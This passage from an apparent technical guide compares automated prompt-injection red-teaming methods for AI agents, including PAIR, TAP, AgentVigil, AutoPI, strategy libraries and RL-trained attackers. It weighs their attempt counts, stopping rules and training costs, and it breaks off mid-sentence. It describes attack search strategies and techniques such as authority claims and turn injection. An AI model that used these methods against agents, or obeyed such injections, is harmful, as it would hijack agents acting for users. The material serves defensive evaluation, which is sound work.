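PAIR's "queries per success" figure is easy to misread because it averages only the requests on which PAIR succeeded. Against GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests, with an average of 23.7 queries per successful request. If each failed request used all 90 allowed queries, PAIR made about 121 queries per success, and a budget based on the published figure would be about a fifth of what is needed.

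TAP, from Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extends PAIR into a tree search. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes four variations of every prompt it has kept.
2. An evaluator model discards variations that have drifted away from the original request.
3. The software sends the rest to the target, and a judge scores each reply from 1 to 10.
4. If none succeeded, the software keeps the ten best-scoring prompts for the next round.

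Ten rounds allow at most 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 attempts. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests and used an average of 22.5 attempts per request. A version that wrote only one variation per prompt succeeded on 48%, even though the researchers restarted it often enough to use more attempts than TAP.

TAP's last step needs a graded score. If an agent test returns only success or failure, all failures tie and the search has no basis for choosing which to develop. A judge model can supply partial scores, but its early verdicts can be unreliable, as they were in Hofer and colleagues' tests. Damianakis and Psounis note that other researchers have since adapted both PAIR and TAP to prompt injection.

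*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) gets a graded score another way, by testing each attack template on many scenarios. Each result is only a yes or no, but a template that works in 12 of 40 scenarios scores higher than one that works in 3. The templates are reusable, with slots for the user's task and the attacker's goal. The search improves them with a method borrowed from fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs.

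The search starts from a collection of known templates. In each round, it picks a promising one, and a small model shortens, expands or rephrases it, combines it with another, or writes a similar one. The new template's score is the share of scenarios it breaks, plus a bonus for scenarios that no earlier template broke.

On AgentDojo, the search wrote three new templates in each of ten rounds and tested each on a sampled quarter of the tasks. Against OpenAI's o3-mini, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded in 38% of scenarios and the starting collection in 63%, which the search raised to 71%. On a benchmark for web agents, the corresponding figures against GPT-4o were 36%, 54% and 70%. The starting collection therefore accounted for at least half of the gain on each benchmark. When the AgentDojo search started from the benchmark's own attacks instead, it stopped improving after about four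 rounds.

AutoPI, by Damianakis and Psounis, searches each scenario separately:

1. It tries a fixed seed, which is a ready-made attack template.
2. It sweeps through a catalogue of 132 injection techniques. The attacker reads the definition of each and writes one short line that uses it.
3. It rewrites each failed line up to three times, keeping the technique but changing the angle. The attacker sees recent failed rewrites, the judge's diagnoses and the document that will surround the line.
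4. It stops at the first success or when the budget runs out.

The seed and the sweep take up to 1 + 132 = 133 attempts, and the rewrites raise the maximum to 1 + 132 × 4 = 529. Another version skips the sweep and rewrites the seed up to 600 times, for a maximum of 601 attempts.

Whether rewriting the seed or running the full sweep breaks more scenarios depends on the seed. With 529 attempts per scenario on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, rewriting the benchmark's own seed broke 67.0% of scenarios and the full sweep broke 42.9%, although the sweep succeeded with more techniques. On IPI Arena, the same seed broke no scenarios unless it was rewritten. Rewriting it broke 12 of the 41 scenarios, and the full sweep broke 14. As with AgentVigil, a good starting text made a large difference, so a team should collect known attacks before it uses many attempts on search.

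The table compares the methods. The last column assumes that all attempts that don't depend on each other's results run at once.

| Method | What the next candidate depends on | Most attempts per scenario | Fewest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | Nothing | Any number | 1 |
| PAIR | Earlier results in the same stream | 90 | 3 |
| TAP | The best-scoring earlier prompts | 340 | 10 |
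| AgentVigil on AgentDojo | Results of earlier templates across scenarios | One per template | 11, including the starting collection |
| AutoPI, seed and sweep | The catalogue | 133 | 2 |
| AutoPI, with rewrites | Why each line failed | 529 | 5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | Why earlier rewrites failed | 601 | 601 |

### Sequential or independent attempts

Wallace and colleagues found that independent and sequential attempts both did better as the number of attempts rose, and that the advantage of sequential attempts mentioned earlier grew. Each test was a conversation with a high-priority instruction and an empty slot in a lower-priority message, such as the user's. The attacker had to fill the slot with text that made a GPT-5-series model break the instruction. It either wrote N independent attacks or made N attempts in sequence, seeing the results of earlier ones. Both methods used the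 same internal model as the attacker, which the researchers prompted but did not train further for the experiment.

Sequential search's growing lead seems to conflict with PAIR's preference for short streams. The most likely explanation is that the attackers differed. Chao and colleagues mainly used Mixtral, an open model from 2023, which saw only its earlier prompts, the replies and the scores. OpenAI's attacker had the fuller feedback described earlier and could write code to generate new attacks. Long sequences help only if the attacker can learn from a long history. A team can check this on a few scenarios by comparing three ways to divide 60 attempts per scenario: 60 single tries, 20 streams of three, and three streams of 20. Neither study used long agent tasks, where each failed run gives the attacker far more to read.

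Sequential search is slow. At four minutes per run, roughly the average for the browser tasks described earlier, 601 rewrites in a row would take 40 hours for a single scenario. In the tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, two GPUs produced about 100 attempts per minute with AutoPI but only about two with PIMiner, the attacker with a strategy library. PIMiner is slower partly because it works through each scenario in sequence and partly because it writes much more text per attempt.

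The attacker's prompts also get longer if it rereads a summary of every earlier attempt. Its total input then grows with the square of the number of attempts, just as the target's grows with the square of the number of steps. With 2,000-token summaries, the attacker rereads a total of 380,000 tokens over 20 attempts and 9.9 million over 100. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, the rereading for 100 attempts costs about $3 with caching, or about $50 if every rollout outlasts the five-minute cache. Both are small compared with the $332 that 100 rollouts of the 100-step task would cost. Full records would be 155,000 tokens each, so only six would fit in a one-million-token prompt.

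### When to give up on a scenario

Earlier, every scenario was equally hard, so the average number of attempts per finding didn't depend on the cap. Now suppose that each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success in half of 100 scenarios and a 0.001 chance in the other half. The team doesn't know which scenarios are which, and it stops working on a scenario after the first success.

With a cap of 20 attempts per scenario, the team can expect to break about 44 easy scenarios and one hard one, using about 1,430 attempts, 990 of them on hard scenarios. With a cap of 200, it can expect to break all 50 easy scenarios and nine hard ones, for 59 findings from 9,568 attempts. Raising the cap from 20 to 200 takes about 575 more attempts for each extra finding.

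Cost rises steeply, which that average does not show. The last two columns compare each cap with the one above it, using the $3.32 cost of the 100-step run.

| Cap | Findings | Attempts | Attempts per extra finding | Cost per extra finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.1 | 823 | 25 | $83 |
| 20 | 44.9 | 1,430 | 51 | $170 |
| 40 | 51.2 | 2,454 | 162 | $540 |
| 100 | 54.8 | 5,260 | 790 | $2,600 |
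| 200 | 59.1 | 9,568 | 1,000 | $3,300 |

Going from 20 to 40 attempts per scenario is still fairly worthwhile, because about six easy scenarios remain in which the first 20 attempts all failed by chance. After 40 failures, a scenario is almost certainly hard.

This suggests a rule for choosing the cap. After k failures, the chance that the next attempt works is:

(0.1 × 0.9^k + 0.001 × 0.999^k) ÷ (0.9^k + 0.999^k)

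The chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 5% at the start to 1.2% after 20 failures and 0.25% after 40. The team should stop when this chance, multiplied by the value of a finding, is less than the cost of an attempt. If a finding is worth as much as 100 attempts cost, the cap is 23 attempts. A real team won't know the two success rates in advance, but it can plot its findings against attempts during the campaign and see where the curve flattens.

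AutoPI's results show a similar pattern. The table is calculated from the published totals for AgentDojo.

| Stage | Qwen3.6-35B: attempts | Newly broken scenarios | Claude Haiku 5.5: attempts | Newly broken scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 946 | 98 | 97 | 4 |
| Sweep | about 90,000 | 133 | about 11,300 | 1 |
| Rewrites | about 214,000 | 175 | about 33,100 | 1 |

Against Qwen, the number of attempts per newly broken scenario rose from about 10 with the seed to 680 in the sweep and 1,200 in the rewrites. Against Haiku, the last finding took 33,100 attempts, which would cost about $110,000 at the price of the 100-step run. The stages use different methods, so the rise isn't only because the remaining scenarios are harder.

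Whether to raise the cap depends on how else the team could use the extra attempts. In the 100-scenario example, raising the cap from 20 to 200 takes about 8,140 more attempts and yields 14 more findings. If the team used those attempts on new scenarios of the same mixed difficulty, with a cap of 20, it could test about 570 and expect about 256 findings. Many of these might repeat the same technique, though, and the team may not have 570 more scenarios that matter.

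The larger cap makes sense when a successful attack would do serious harm, such as making an irreversible payment, and outsiders can easily try many times. A stranger who could send 1,000 varied emails, each with a 0.001 chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The larger cap makes less sense just before a fix for the easy cases, because the hard scenarios will need retesting afterwards.

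A team can also raise the cap for only some scenarios. After 20 attempts on each, about 55 scenarios remain unbroken. Raising the cap to 200 for the ten most serious of these would use about 1,480 more attempts and break two or three of them.

### Rules that save attempts

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source testing framework from Tencent, limits the number of attempts it makes when testing an agent through conversation. The framework first profiles what the agent can do. If the agent lacks the capability that an attack needs, the framework sends at most one light probe. Otherwise it starts with direct requests, moves to disguises such as role play or encoding only after a refusal, and tries openly adversarial prompts last. It stops testing for a type of weakness after one confirmed case, and its report includes the number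 of exchanges as a measure of effort. Yang and colleagues do not report how many attempts these rules save.

An injection can't make an agent send money if the agent has no payment tool, and reading the list of tools uses no attempts. A stronger check of whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal is to give it that goal as an ordinary user request. Damianakis and Psounis did this 50 times per scenario to estimate the highest success rate any attack could reach. If the agent tries the task but never completes it, more injections probably won't succeed. If the agent refuses, injections may still be worth trying because one may get around the refusal.

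Three such runs per scenario reduce the total number of runs if they remove more than 15% of scenarios from a search capped at 20 attempts per scenario, or more than 1.5% from one capped at 200. It therefore makes sense to check a scenario only after the first 20 attempts on it have failed.

**Starting with light probes** saves money when heavier attacks need longer conversations. In an indirect injection test, however, a simple injected line and an elaborate one both take about one rollout, so the attacker should usually try the technique most likely to work first, as AutoPI does for most of its sweep. Simple probes are still useful for showing how little effort an attack takes.

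Stopping each scenario at its first success cuts the 100-scenario example from 2,000 attempts to 1,430 and breaks just as many scenarios. With a cap of 200 attempts per scenario instead of 20, it saves more than half. The team should rerun a success before stopping, since a mistaken verdict would end the search too soon. Stopping also misses other techniques that would have worked, so AutoPI can instead continue until the budget runs out.

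TAP's evaluator removes off-topic prompts before the target sees them. Without this step, Mehrotra and colleagues needed 55.4 attempts per request instead of 22.5, and the success rate fell from 84% to 72%. They suggest that off-topic prompts sometimes took the place of useful ones when the software kept only the ten best.

Suppose screening costs g per candidate and a rollout costs c. The screen passes a share r of all candidates and a share w of those that would work. If a candidate's chance of success is p, then:

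cost per success = (g + r·c) / (w·p)

This is lower than c/p, the cost without screening, when g/c + r is less than w. In the 100-step example, if one unscreened candidate in 30 works, a two-cent screen that passes half of all candidates and 90% of the working ones cuts the cost per success from $100 to $56. If the same screen passed only half of the working ones, it would be no better than discarding candidates at random.

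TAP's evaluator only checks whether a prompt still asks for the right thing, which is fairly easy. The equivalent for agents is to discard injections that omit the attacker's goal or break the format of the tool result. Predicting which valid injections will work is much harder, and a screen that always rejects one technique hides any weakness the agent has to it. The team should therefore run a random sample of the rejected candidates.

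### Bandit and Bayesian methods

A bandit method uses results so far to decide which technique to try next, balancing techniques that have worked against those with few trials. The name comes from slot machines with unknown payouts. A common rule, UCB1, picks the option with the highest value of:

average success + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of attempts and n is the number spent on the option being scored. After 100 attempts, a technique with 5 successes in 50 tries scores 0.10 + 0.43 = 0.53. One with no successes in 5 tries scores 1.36, so it gets the next attempt.

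AgentVigil uses UCB1 to choose templates. It has been tested on agents, but only with older models and mostly short tasks. When Wang, Siu and colleagues replaced both UCB1 and their scoring with random choice, the search improved much more slowly. Their test doesn't separate the effect of UCB1 from that of the scoring.

Success rates against robust targets are typically so low that the exploration term in UCB1 outweighs them, and the method tries every option about equally for a long time. Reliably distinguishing a 3% success rate from a 6% one takes about 750 attempts per technique. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which chooses among attack styles for language models, reports an advantage only when the budget allows enough exploration. With 20 attempts per scenario, a bandit has to combine results from many scenarios to learn anything useful.

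*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) divides attempts among 30 fixed attacks on chat models, with at most five tries per request. One of its methods, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each attack. For each request, it draws a random value from every range and tries the attacks in order of those values, highest first. An attack that worked 60% of the time in earlier tests starts with an estimated success rate of 57%, which falls to 24% after ten failures. The method helped most when a new defence had made the earlier results misleading.

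A simpler method, trying attacks in order of past success, also worked well against GPT-5.2. It succeeded for 36% of requests on the first try and 77% within five. Also using a language model to assess how well each attack suited the request raised these figures to 39% and 79%.

Two other systems also use bandits. *RedTWIZ* (2025) used one to choose among attack strategies in a competition that limited each team's interactions. It compared its planners on the chat model Llama 3.1 8B. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compared two bandit settings over 10,000 trials. The more aggressive setting succeeded more often, but the more cautious one produced more varied attacks.

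Bayesian optimization estimates how untested candidates will perform based on their similarity to tested ones. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used it to find more varied failures than earlier methods did with the same limited number of queries. They tested generative models, not agents that use tools.

### Lessons from testing automated vehicles

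Engineers who test automated vehicles also have to choose between fast, rough tests and slow, accurate ones. Multi-fidelity methods combine the two. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) first runs a sample of driving scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one, then trains a classifier to predict when their pass/fail results will match. During the search, it runs each scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier predicts a match with high confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise.

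This approach found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Choosing the simulator at random did not produce the same gains. The potential saving is larger for agents, because a cheap model can cost less than a thirtieth as much per run as an expensive one, whereas the simple simulator was only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed one.

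The method is harder to apply to prompt injection. An injection is free text, whereas a driving scenario in these tests had at most 11 adjustable values, such as a pedestrian's speed. The simulator also measured how close the car came to a collision, but a failed injection may give no sign of how close it came to succeeding. Successful injections are also rare, so accuracy is as misleading here as it was for stopping runs early. A classifier that always predicted that a surrogate and the real target would agree would usually be right, but the search would then never use the real target.

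Two earlier papers divide the search between simulators of different accuracy. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) lets the optimizer choose both the next test and the simulator to run it in. This method found failures about as well as a search that used only the most accurate simulator, with much less computation. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) used failures from a less accurate simulator as demonstrations for a search in a more accurate one. That search found failures faster than a search from scratch.

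All three studies tested vehicles or other controllers, so they don't show how much a red team would save on language-model agents. Using demonstrations is the easiest idea to try. When an attack that worked on a surrogate fails on the real target, the attacker can try a few rewrites of it instead of discarding it.

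## Deciding whether to pay for a trained attacker in advance

The search methods in the previous section need no training, but a team can also prepare once in advance so that each later finding takes fewer attempts. It can train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, or have a model write up what worked in earlier attacks as a library that later attackers read. Both options use target calls before the campaign has found anything. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how many findings the team needs and how much a rollout costs.

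### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

As described earlier, an attacker in training learns nothing from a group of candidates that all fail. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, deal with the next problem, which is learning from very few successes. They start from a standard training method called GRPO, which scores each candidate against its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

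If one candidate in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. The 15 failures together therefore affect the update as much as the one success, although each failure rules out only one wording and gives little information about what would work. PISmith multiplies the advantage of successes, by a factor of up to five in the paper's example, and reduces the factor to one as successes become common.

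An attacker with only a few successes to learn from also tends to copy them until all its candidates look alike, and then it stops finding anything new. PISmith adds a reward for varied output, which is largest when few attacks succeed. It switches this reward off once the output is varied enough, because otherwise the attacker drifts into incoherent text.

RL-Hammer, the earlier method from Wen and colleagues, trains one attacker against an easy target and a hard one together. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues quote single-attack success rates against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent of 95% for PISmith, 86% for RL-Hammer and 11% for plain GRPO.

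PISmith and RL-Hammer need many rollouts. *AutoDojo* (2026), which compares its own untrained attacker with both methods, gives their published schedules. On AgentDojo, PISmith pairs 7 attacker goals with 40 user tasks to make 280 scenarios, then writes 16 candidates per scenario in each of ten rounds, for a total of 44,800 attempts. RL-Hammer's schedule has 20 rounds with 32 candidates per scenario. On the 310 InjecAgent cases that *Heads of Security* (2026) used to train RL-Hammer attackers, that would be 198,400 candidates, not counting the second target.

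A trained attacker may work on only one target. *Heads of Security* reports that, on 100 attacker goals held out from training, RL-Hammer attackers trained against the open model GPT-OSS-20B succeeded at most 4% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna. An attacker trained against Luna, with GPT-OSS-20B as the easy partner, succeeded 36% to 40% of the time. In earlier tests, Yin and colleagues had no success with RL-Hammer against Luna, but they used a much older model as the easy partner and a harder benchmark.

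Training an attacker can also produce no findings, and the team has to pay for it either way. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), 20 rounds of RL-Hammer produced an attack that worked on an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B agent but none that worked on the version trained to resist injections.

### Sharing the cost with robustness training

GPT-Red took by far the most compute to train of any published attacker. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production GPT-5-series model. They call this the largest published safety training run of its kind, but do not give a figure in dollars or GPU-hours.

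The attacker was trained through self-play, at the same time as a group of defender models. The attacker earns a reward for a valid, successful attack, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another.

In self-play, the result of each final rollout updates both the attacker and the defender. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6 and to test the finished model. It had used earlier versions of GPT-Red the same way since GPT-5.2. These uses spread the cost of the attacker over the findings, the robustness training and the evaluation of several models.

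Some evidence suggests that this training helped more than prompting a strong model. In smaller experiments on direct prompt injection, defenders trained against a self-play attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. Training only the attacker also gave worse results. The attacker became good at beating the defender it trained against, but it did worse against others and was more likely to repeat one style of attack.

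GPT-Red's advantage over an untrained attacker seems to lie in harder scenarios. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A team whose agent still has easily exploited weaknesses could therefore start with an untrained attacker and pay for training only after fixing them.

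An outside evaluator usually can't retrain the target, so the findings alone have to justify the cost of training an attacker. A developer can count part of that cost as robustness training, but only if it will use the attacks to retrain the target.

### Building a strategy library

PIMiner, by Wang and colleagues, stores its experience in a library of text files instead of model weights. The library starts with only a template. Each strategy file records the general recipe for a technique, the targets and tasks on which it has worked, full examples of successful attacks, and the conditions under which the technique fails.

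For each scenario, a separate model, the router, reads a summary of every strategy and picks up to three files for the attacker to read. If nothing fits, it can pick the blank template, and the attacker starts from scratch.

The attacker then makes up to ten attempts, drawing on three kinds of memory:

- **The strategy files** chosen by the router, which carry over from one benchmark or target to the next.
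- **Notes on earlier scenarios** in the same campaign, including the last attack tried in each and why it worked or failed. These notes have a limit of 20,000 characters by default.
- **The history of the current scenario**, with each earlier attack, the agent's response and the attacker's analysis of it.

PIMiner runs five attackers at a time by default and starts a new one whenever a scenario finishes. Later attackers can therefore read notes from more scenarios than the first five could.

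After a full pass over one benchmark and one target, another model updates the library. If a success fits an existing strategy, the model adds it as an example. If the success extends that strategy to a new kind of task, the model also widens the strategy's description. Only an attack with a new mechanism gets its own file. The model looks for patterns in the failures too, so a pass with no successes can still narrow a strategy's description. Every change must cite a specific attack. Wang and colleagues made eight such passes, which produced seven strategies, and then froze the library for testing.

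The parts of the system were tested on IPI Arena against four target models that were not used to build the library. The router cut the length of the attacker's prompts by 43% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attack success fell by 1.2 percentage points with Haiku, about one scenario on one target, and rose by 7.5 points with Sonnet.

Removing either the strategy library or the notes on earlier scenarios lowered the success rate with both attackers. Removing both, which left only the history of the current scenario, lowered it by 19.8 points for Haiku and 17.8 points for Sonnet. Each also helped without the other. A team without the budget to build a library could therefore still gain from passing notes between scenarios, which needs no target calls in advance.

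Other attackers can use the library too. Wang and colleagues added it to PAIR, which revises prompts in short streams, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o-mini as the target. The success rate rose from 14% to 52%.

PISmith trained a separate attacker for each of three target models, while PIMiner used one library for all of them. On AgentDojo, PIMiner did better than PISmith against GPT-5-nano (53% to 38%) but worse against GPT-4o-mini (73% to 78%) and GPT-4.1-nano (63% to 81%). The comparison is rough because PIMiner's results come from 30 sampled scenarios and PISmith's are taken from its own paper. GPT-5-nano was also one of the models used to build PIMiner's library.

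### The break-even number of findings

Let F be the fixed cost, u the cost per finding without preparation and v the cost per finding with it. Preparation pays for itself after this many findings:

break-even findings = F ÷ (u − v)

If v is higher than u, preparation never pays for itself.

The table shows what is known about fixed costs. Damianakis and Psounis measured the PIMiner figure and one training stage of Climbing the Hill on their own hardware. They used that stage to estimate the three-stage total. The last column shows what the target calls alone would cost at $3.32 each, the price of the earlier 100-step run.

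| Preparation | Target calls | Compute | Target calls at $3.32 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMiner's library | 633 | about 2 GPU-hours | $2,100 |
| Climbing the Hill, one stage | 28,800 | 26 GPU-hours | $96,000 |
| PISmith's AgentDojo schedule | 44,800 | not reported | $149,000 |
| Climbing the Hill, three stages | about 90,000 | about 78 GPU-hours | $299,000 |
| GPT-Red | not reported | similar to the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5-series model | – |

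Suppose an untrained attacker needs 100 attempts per finding and a prepared one needs 10. If target calls make up nearly all the cost, preparation saves 90 calls per finding. PIMiner's library would then break even after 7 findings, and three stages of Climbing the Hill after 1,000. The price of a call doesn't change these break-even points, because it scales the fixed cost and the saving equally.

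The break-even number falls if the team trains on cheaper tasks than it attacks. At 21 cents per call, the price of the earlier 10-step run, 90,000 training calls would cost $18,900. With a saving of about $300 per finding on the 100-step task, the team would break even at 63 findings instead of 1,000. Yin and colleagues' attacker carried over from one benchmark to another, but both have short tasks. Nobody has shown that an attacker trained on short tasks saves this many attempts on long ones.

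These calculations count repeats of one technique as separate findings. If the team values only new techniques, the break-even number is harder to reach, because trained attackers tend to repeat the few techniques that work best. The team also has to reach that number before the target changes enough to require retraining the attacker.

A team can avoid most of the fixed cost by using an attacker that someone else has trained. Yin and colleagues, for example, have released theirs, so other teams pay only to run it.

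### AutoPI's equal-cost comparison

Damianakis and Psounis compared trained and untrained attackers on the 949 AgentDojo scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. They set the budget at the 147 million generated tokens that AutoPI's full sweep used, which they convert to about 51 GPU-hours. They then calculated how many attempts per scenario each other attacker could make within that budget, counting training against it.

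AutoDojo doesn't support AgentDojo's workspace suite, which has 560 of the 949 scenarios, so the last column covers the other three suites.

| Attacker | Preparation | Most attempts per scenario | Broken, all scenarios | Broken, three suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | Reinforcement learning | 41 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | None | 601 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | Strategy library | 32 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
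| AutoPI, full sweep | None | 529 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoDojo | None | 99 per injection point, plus 5 replays | – | 62.2% |

AutoPI's seed strategy used three quarters of its budget, while AutoDojo used about three times its budget, so AutoDojo's 62.2% is an upper limit on what it would have achieved with an equal budget.

A ranking by attempts would look quite different. On the first attempt, Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of scenarios, PIMiner 31.9% and AutoPI's fixed seed 10.4%. Climbing the Hill's first attempt broke almost as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep of up to 529 attempts, and PIMiner's 32 attempts broke more than that sweep. AutoPI's seed strategy overtook PIMiner only because its attempts use so little of the budget on this benchmark that it could make almost 19 times as many.

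### How the training charge affects the result

The comparison counts only part of the training time for Climbing the Hill. Damianakis and Psounis spread the 78 GPU-hours of training over all 99,000 attempts they made with the attacker against Qwen on two benchmarks, which adds 2.8 GPU-seconds to each attempt. For 41 attempts on each of 949 scenarios, this adds up to about 31 GPU-hours. A team that trained the attacker for this campaign alone would have used its whole 51-hour budget before making any attacks.

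If all the training counted toward the campaign's compute, Climbing the Hill would use about 97 GPU-hours in total, compared with 38 for AutoPI's seed strategy. It would still break more scenarios than AutoPI could with similar compute. AutoPI's two strategies together take about 89 GPU-hours and broke 70.6% of scenarios.

Excluding training compute, Climbing the Hill uses about 88 GPU-seconds per broken scenario, while AutoPI's seed strategy uses about 212. The trained attacker therefore saves about 125 GPU-seconds per broken scenario and recovers its training compute after about 2,250 of them, or almost three campaigns of this size. PIMiner uses about 324 GPU-seconds per broken scenario, even excluding the compute for its library, so it would never recover that compute relative to AutoPI's seed strategy on this benchmark.

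Training the attacker from Climbing the Hill probably cost more than the estimated 78 GPU-hours. That figure assumes that the target ran on local hardware in all three stages, but Yin and colleagues trained the released attacker against paid OpenAI models and did not report the cost. A more robust target might also need a fourth stage. If training cost twice the estimate, the break-even number would double to about 4,500.

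### Other reasons for caution

The budget counts only generated tokens, which favours PIMiner because its attacker rereads strategy files and long records. When Wang and colleagues built their library, the attacker read about 49 tokens for every token it wrote. Input tokens take less compute than output tokens, but counting them would reduce the number of attempts PIMiner could make within the budget.

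PIMiner had another advantage, because Damianakis and Psounis built its library on the same benchmark and target model it was tested on, AgentDojo and Qwen3.6-35B. But they ran it with Qwen3.6-35B as the attacker, whereas Wang and colleagues normally use Claude Opus 4.7. A stronger attacker might have broken more scenarios, at a higher price per attempt. These effects work in opposite directions, and the results don't show which was larger.

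AutoPI's seed strategy also had an advantage on AgentDojo, because it starts from the benchmark's own hand-written attack. It had no such advantage on IPI Arena. At equal cost there, PIMiner broke 16 of the 41 scenarios, Climbing the Hill broke 15, AutoPI's full sweep broke 14 and its seed strategy broke 11. The gaps between the first three are too small to rank them.

Preparation made almost no difference against the more robust Claude Haiku 5.5. The fixed seed broke 4 of 97 scenarios, the two prepared attackers broke 5 each, and the two AutoPI strategies that rewrite failed attacks broke 6 each. A large advantage on one target may therefore disappear on another. Neither prepared attacker had trained on Haiku, so these results don't show what training against it directly would achieve.

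Researchers who compare their own method with others also tend to know best how to get good results from their own. Damianakis and Psounis designed AutoPI, but their comparison ranks a competitor first. *AutoDojo* reaches a different result with its own method. Its experiments first compared AutoDojo, RL-Hammer and PISmith using the same number of rollouts against GPT-4o-mini protected by various defences. When RL-Hammer and PISmith, the two trained attackers, then got their full published training schedules, both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith substantially, but AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight of them. The test did not include Climbing the Hill. The trained attackers' improvement suggests that a small training budget can make reinforcement learning look worse than it is.

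### When a target call costs 100 times as much

On AgentDojo, an AutoPI attempt takes only about 0.6 GPU-seconds, so AutoPI can make up for weaker attacks with more attempts. That becomes much harder when rollouts are long. Suppose that the target accounts for 0.6 GPU-seconds of every attempt and that this rises to 60, which is close to the earlier estimate for a 100-step run. The attackers' own work stays the same. If the success rates also stayed the same, the results would be:

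| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Attempts | Running cost now, GPU-hours | Running cost at 100×, GPU-hours | Preparation at 100×, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 38,900 | 19 | 660 | 1,560 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 68.2% | 229,100 | 38 | 3,820 | 0 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | up to 30,400 | 49 | up to 620 | 12 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 305,400 | 51 | 5,090 | 0 |

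Climbing the Hill would now use about 2,220 GPU-hours, including all its training, far fewer than AutoPI's seed strategy, and it would break more scenarios. PIMiner would go from using more GPU-hours than the seed strategy to using about a sixth as many, though it would still break fewer scenarios. Both prepared attackers would also have GPU-hours left for more attempts. With 100 attempts per scenario, Climbing the Hill broke 87.4% of scenarios and PIMiner broke 65.4%.

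The order changes because the number of target calls now determines almost the whole cost. Training uses about 90,000 calls but saves about 190,000 in this campaign. A smaller campaign might not save enough to offset the training. AutoPI's seed strategy averaged 242 attempts per scenario and Climbing the Hill used 41, so it would take about 450 scenarios to save as many calls as the training uses. Offsetting PIMiner's 633 calls would take only about three.

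The calculation is somewhat unfair to AutoPI, because a team with expensive rollouts would stop its search earlier. Raising the cap on the seed strategy from 529 to 601 attempts took about 22,000 more attempts in total and broke only about 11 more scenarios. The success rates come from AgentDojo's short tasks, and any of these attackers might do better or worse on long ones.

Few teams could afford any of these campaigns on long tasks. At $3.32 per attempt, even the 38,900 attempts in Climbing the Hill would cost about $129,000, not counting training. A budget of $20,000 buys about 6,000 attempts, or 20 in each of 300 scenarios, which is too few to train a new attacker on the long task itself. Building a library would use about a tenth of the budget, and using a released attacker would require no spending before the first attack.

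Before choosing, the team can try a released attacker and an untrained one on the same 20 scenarios, giving each attacker ten attempts per scenario. The 400 rollouts would cost at most $1,330, and less if each search stops at its first success. If the released attacker breaks many more scenarios, the team can use it for the rest of the campaign. If both find almost nothing, as happened with Claude Haiku 5.5, the pilot gives no reason to expect an attacker trained in advance to save attempts on this target.

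## Checking which attacks the budget left untried

The comparisons so far count how many scenarios an attacker breaks. An attacker can score well by repeating one technique, but the team then learns almost nothing about the others. A real attacker needs only one technique that works, so the team should also check which techniques its search never properly tried.

### Why a limited search narrows

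An attacker rewarded only for success repeats whatever has already worked. Wallace and colleagues saw this when they trained attackers against a single defender. Training against many defenders helped, especially when the defenders resisted different kinds of attack. The researchers judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks mostly by reading them, so there is no coverage figure to compare with other attackers.

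Damianakis and Psounis labelled the techniques in several attackers' successful attacks on AgentDojo. More than 99% of the successes from Climbing the Hill included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to act. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes.

Training a model on such repetitive attacks can make it more vulnerable to other kinds. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added attacks built on just two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

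The results of a general search can also understate how effective a technique is, even when the search could have used it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4, in which an adaptive attacker broke 40% of a set of tool-use scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts each. An attacker restricted to turn injection, which makes planted text look as if it came from a more trusted part of the conversation, broke 64% of the same scenarios. An evaluator with only the first result would have reported that the model withstood attack in 60% of scenarios, although turn injection alone could reduce that to 36%.

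The general rule is:

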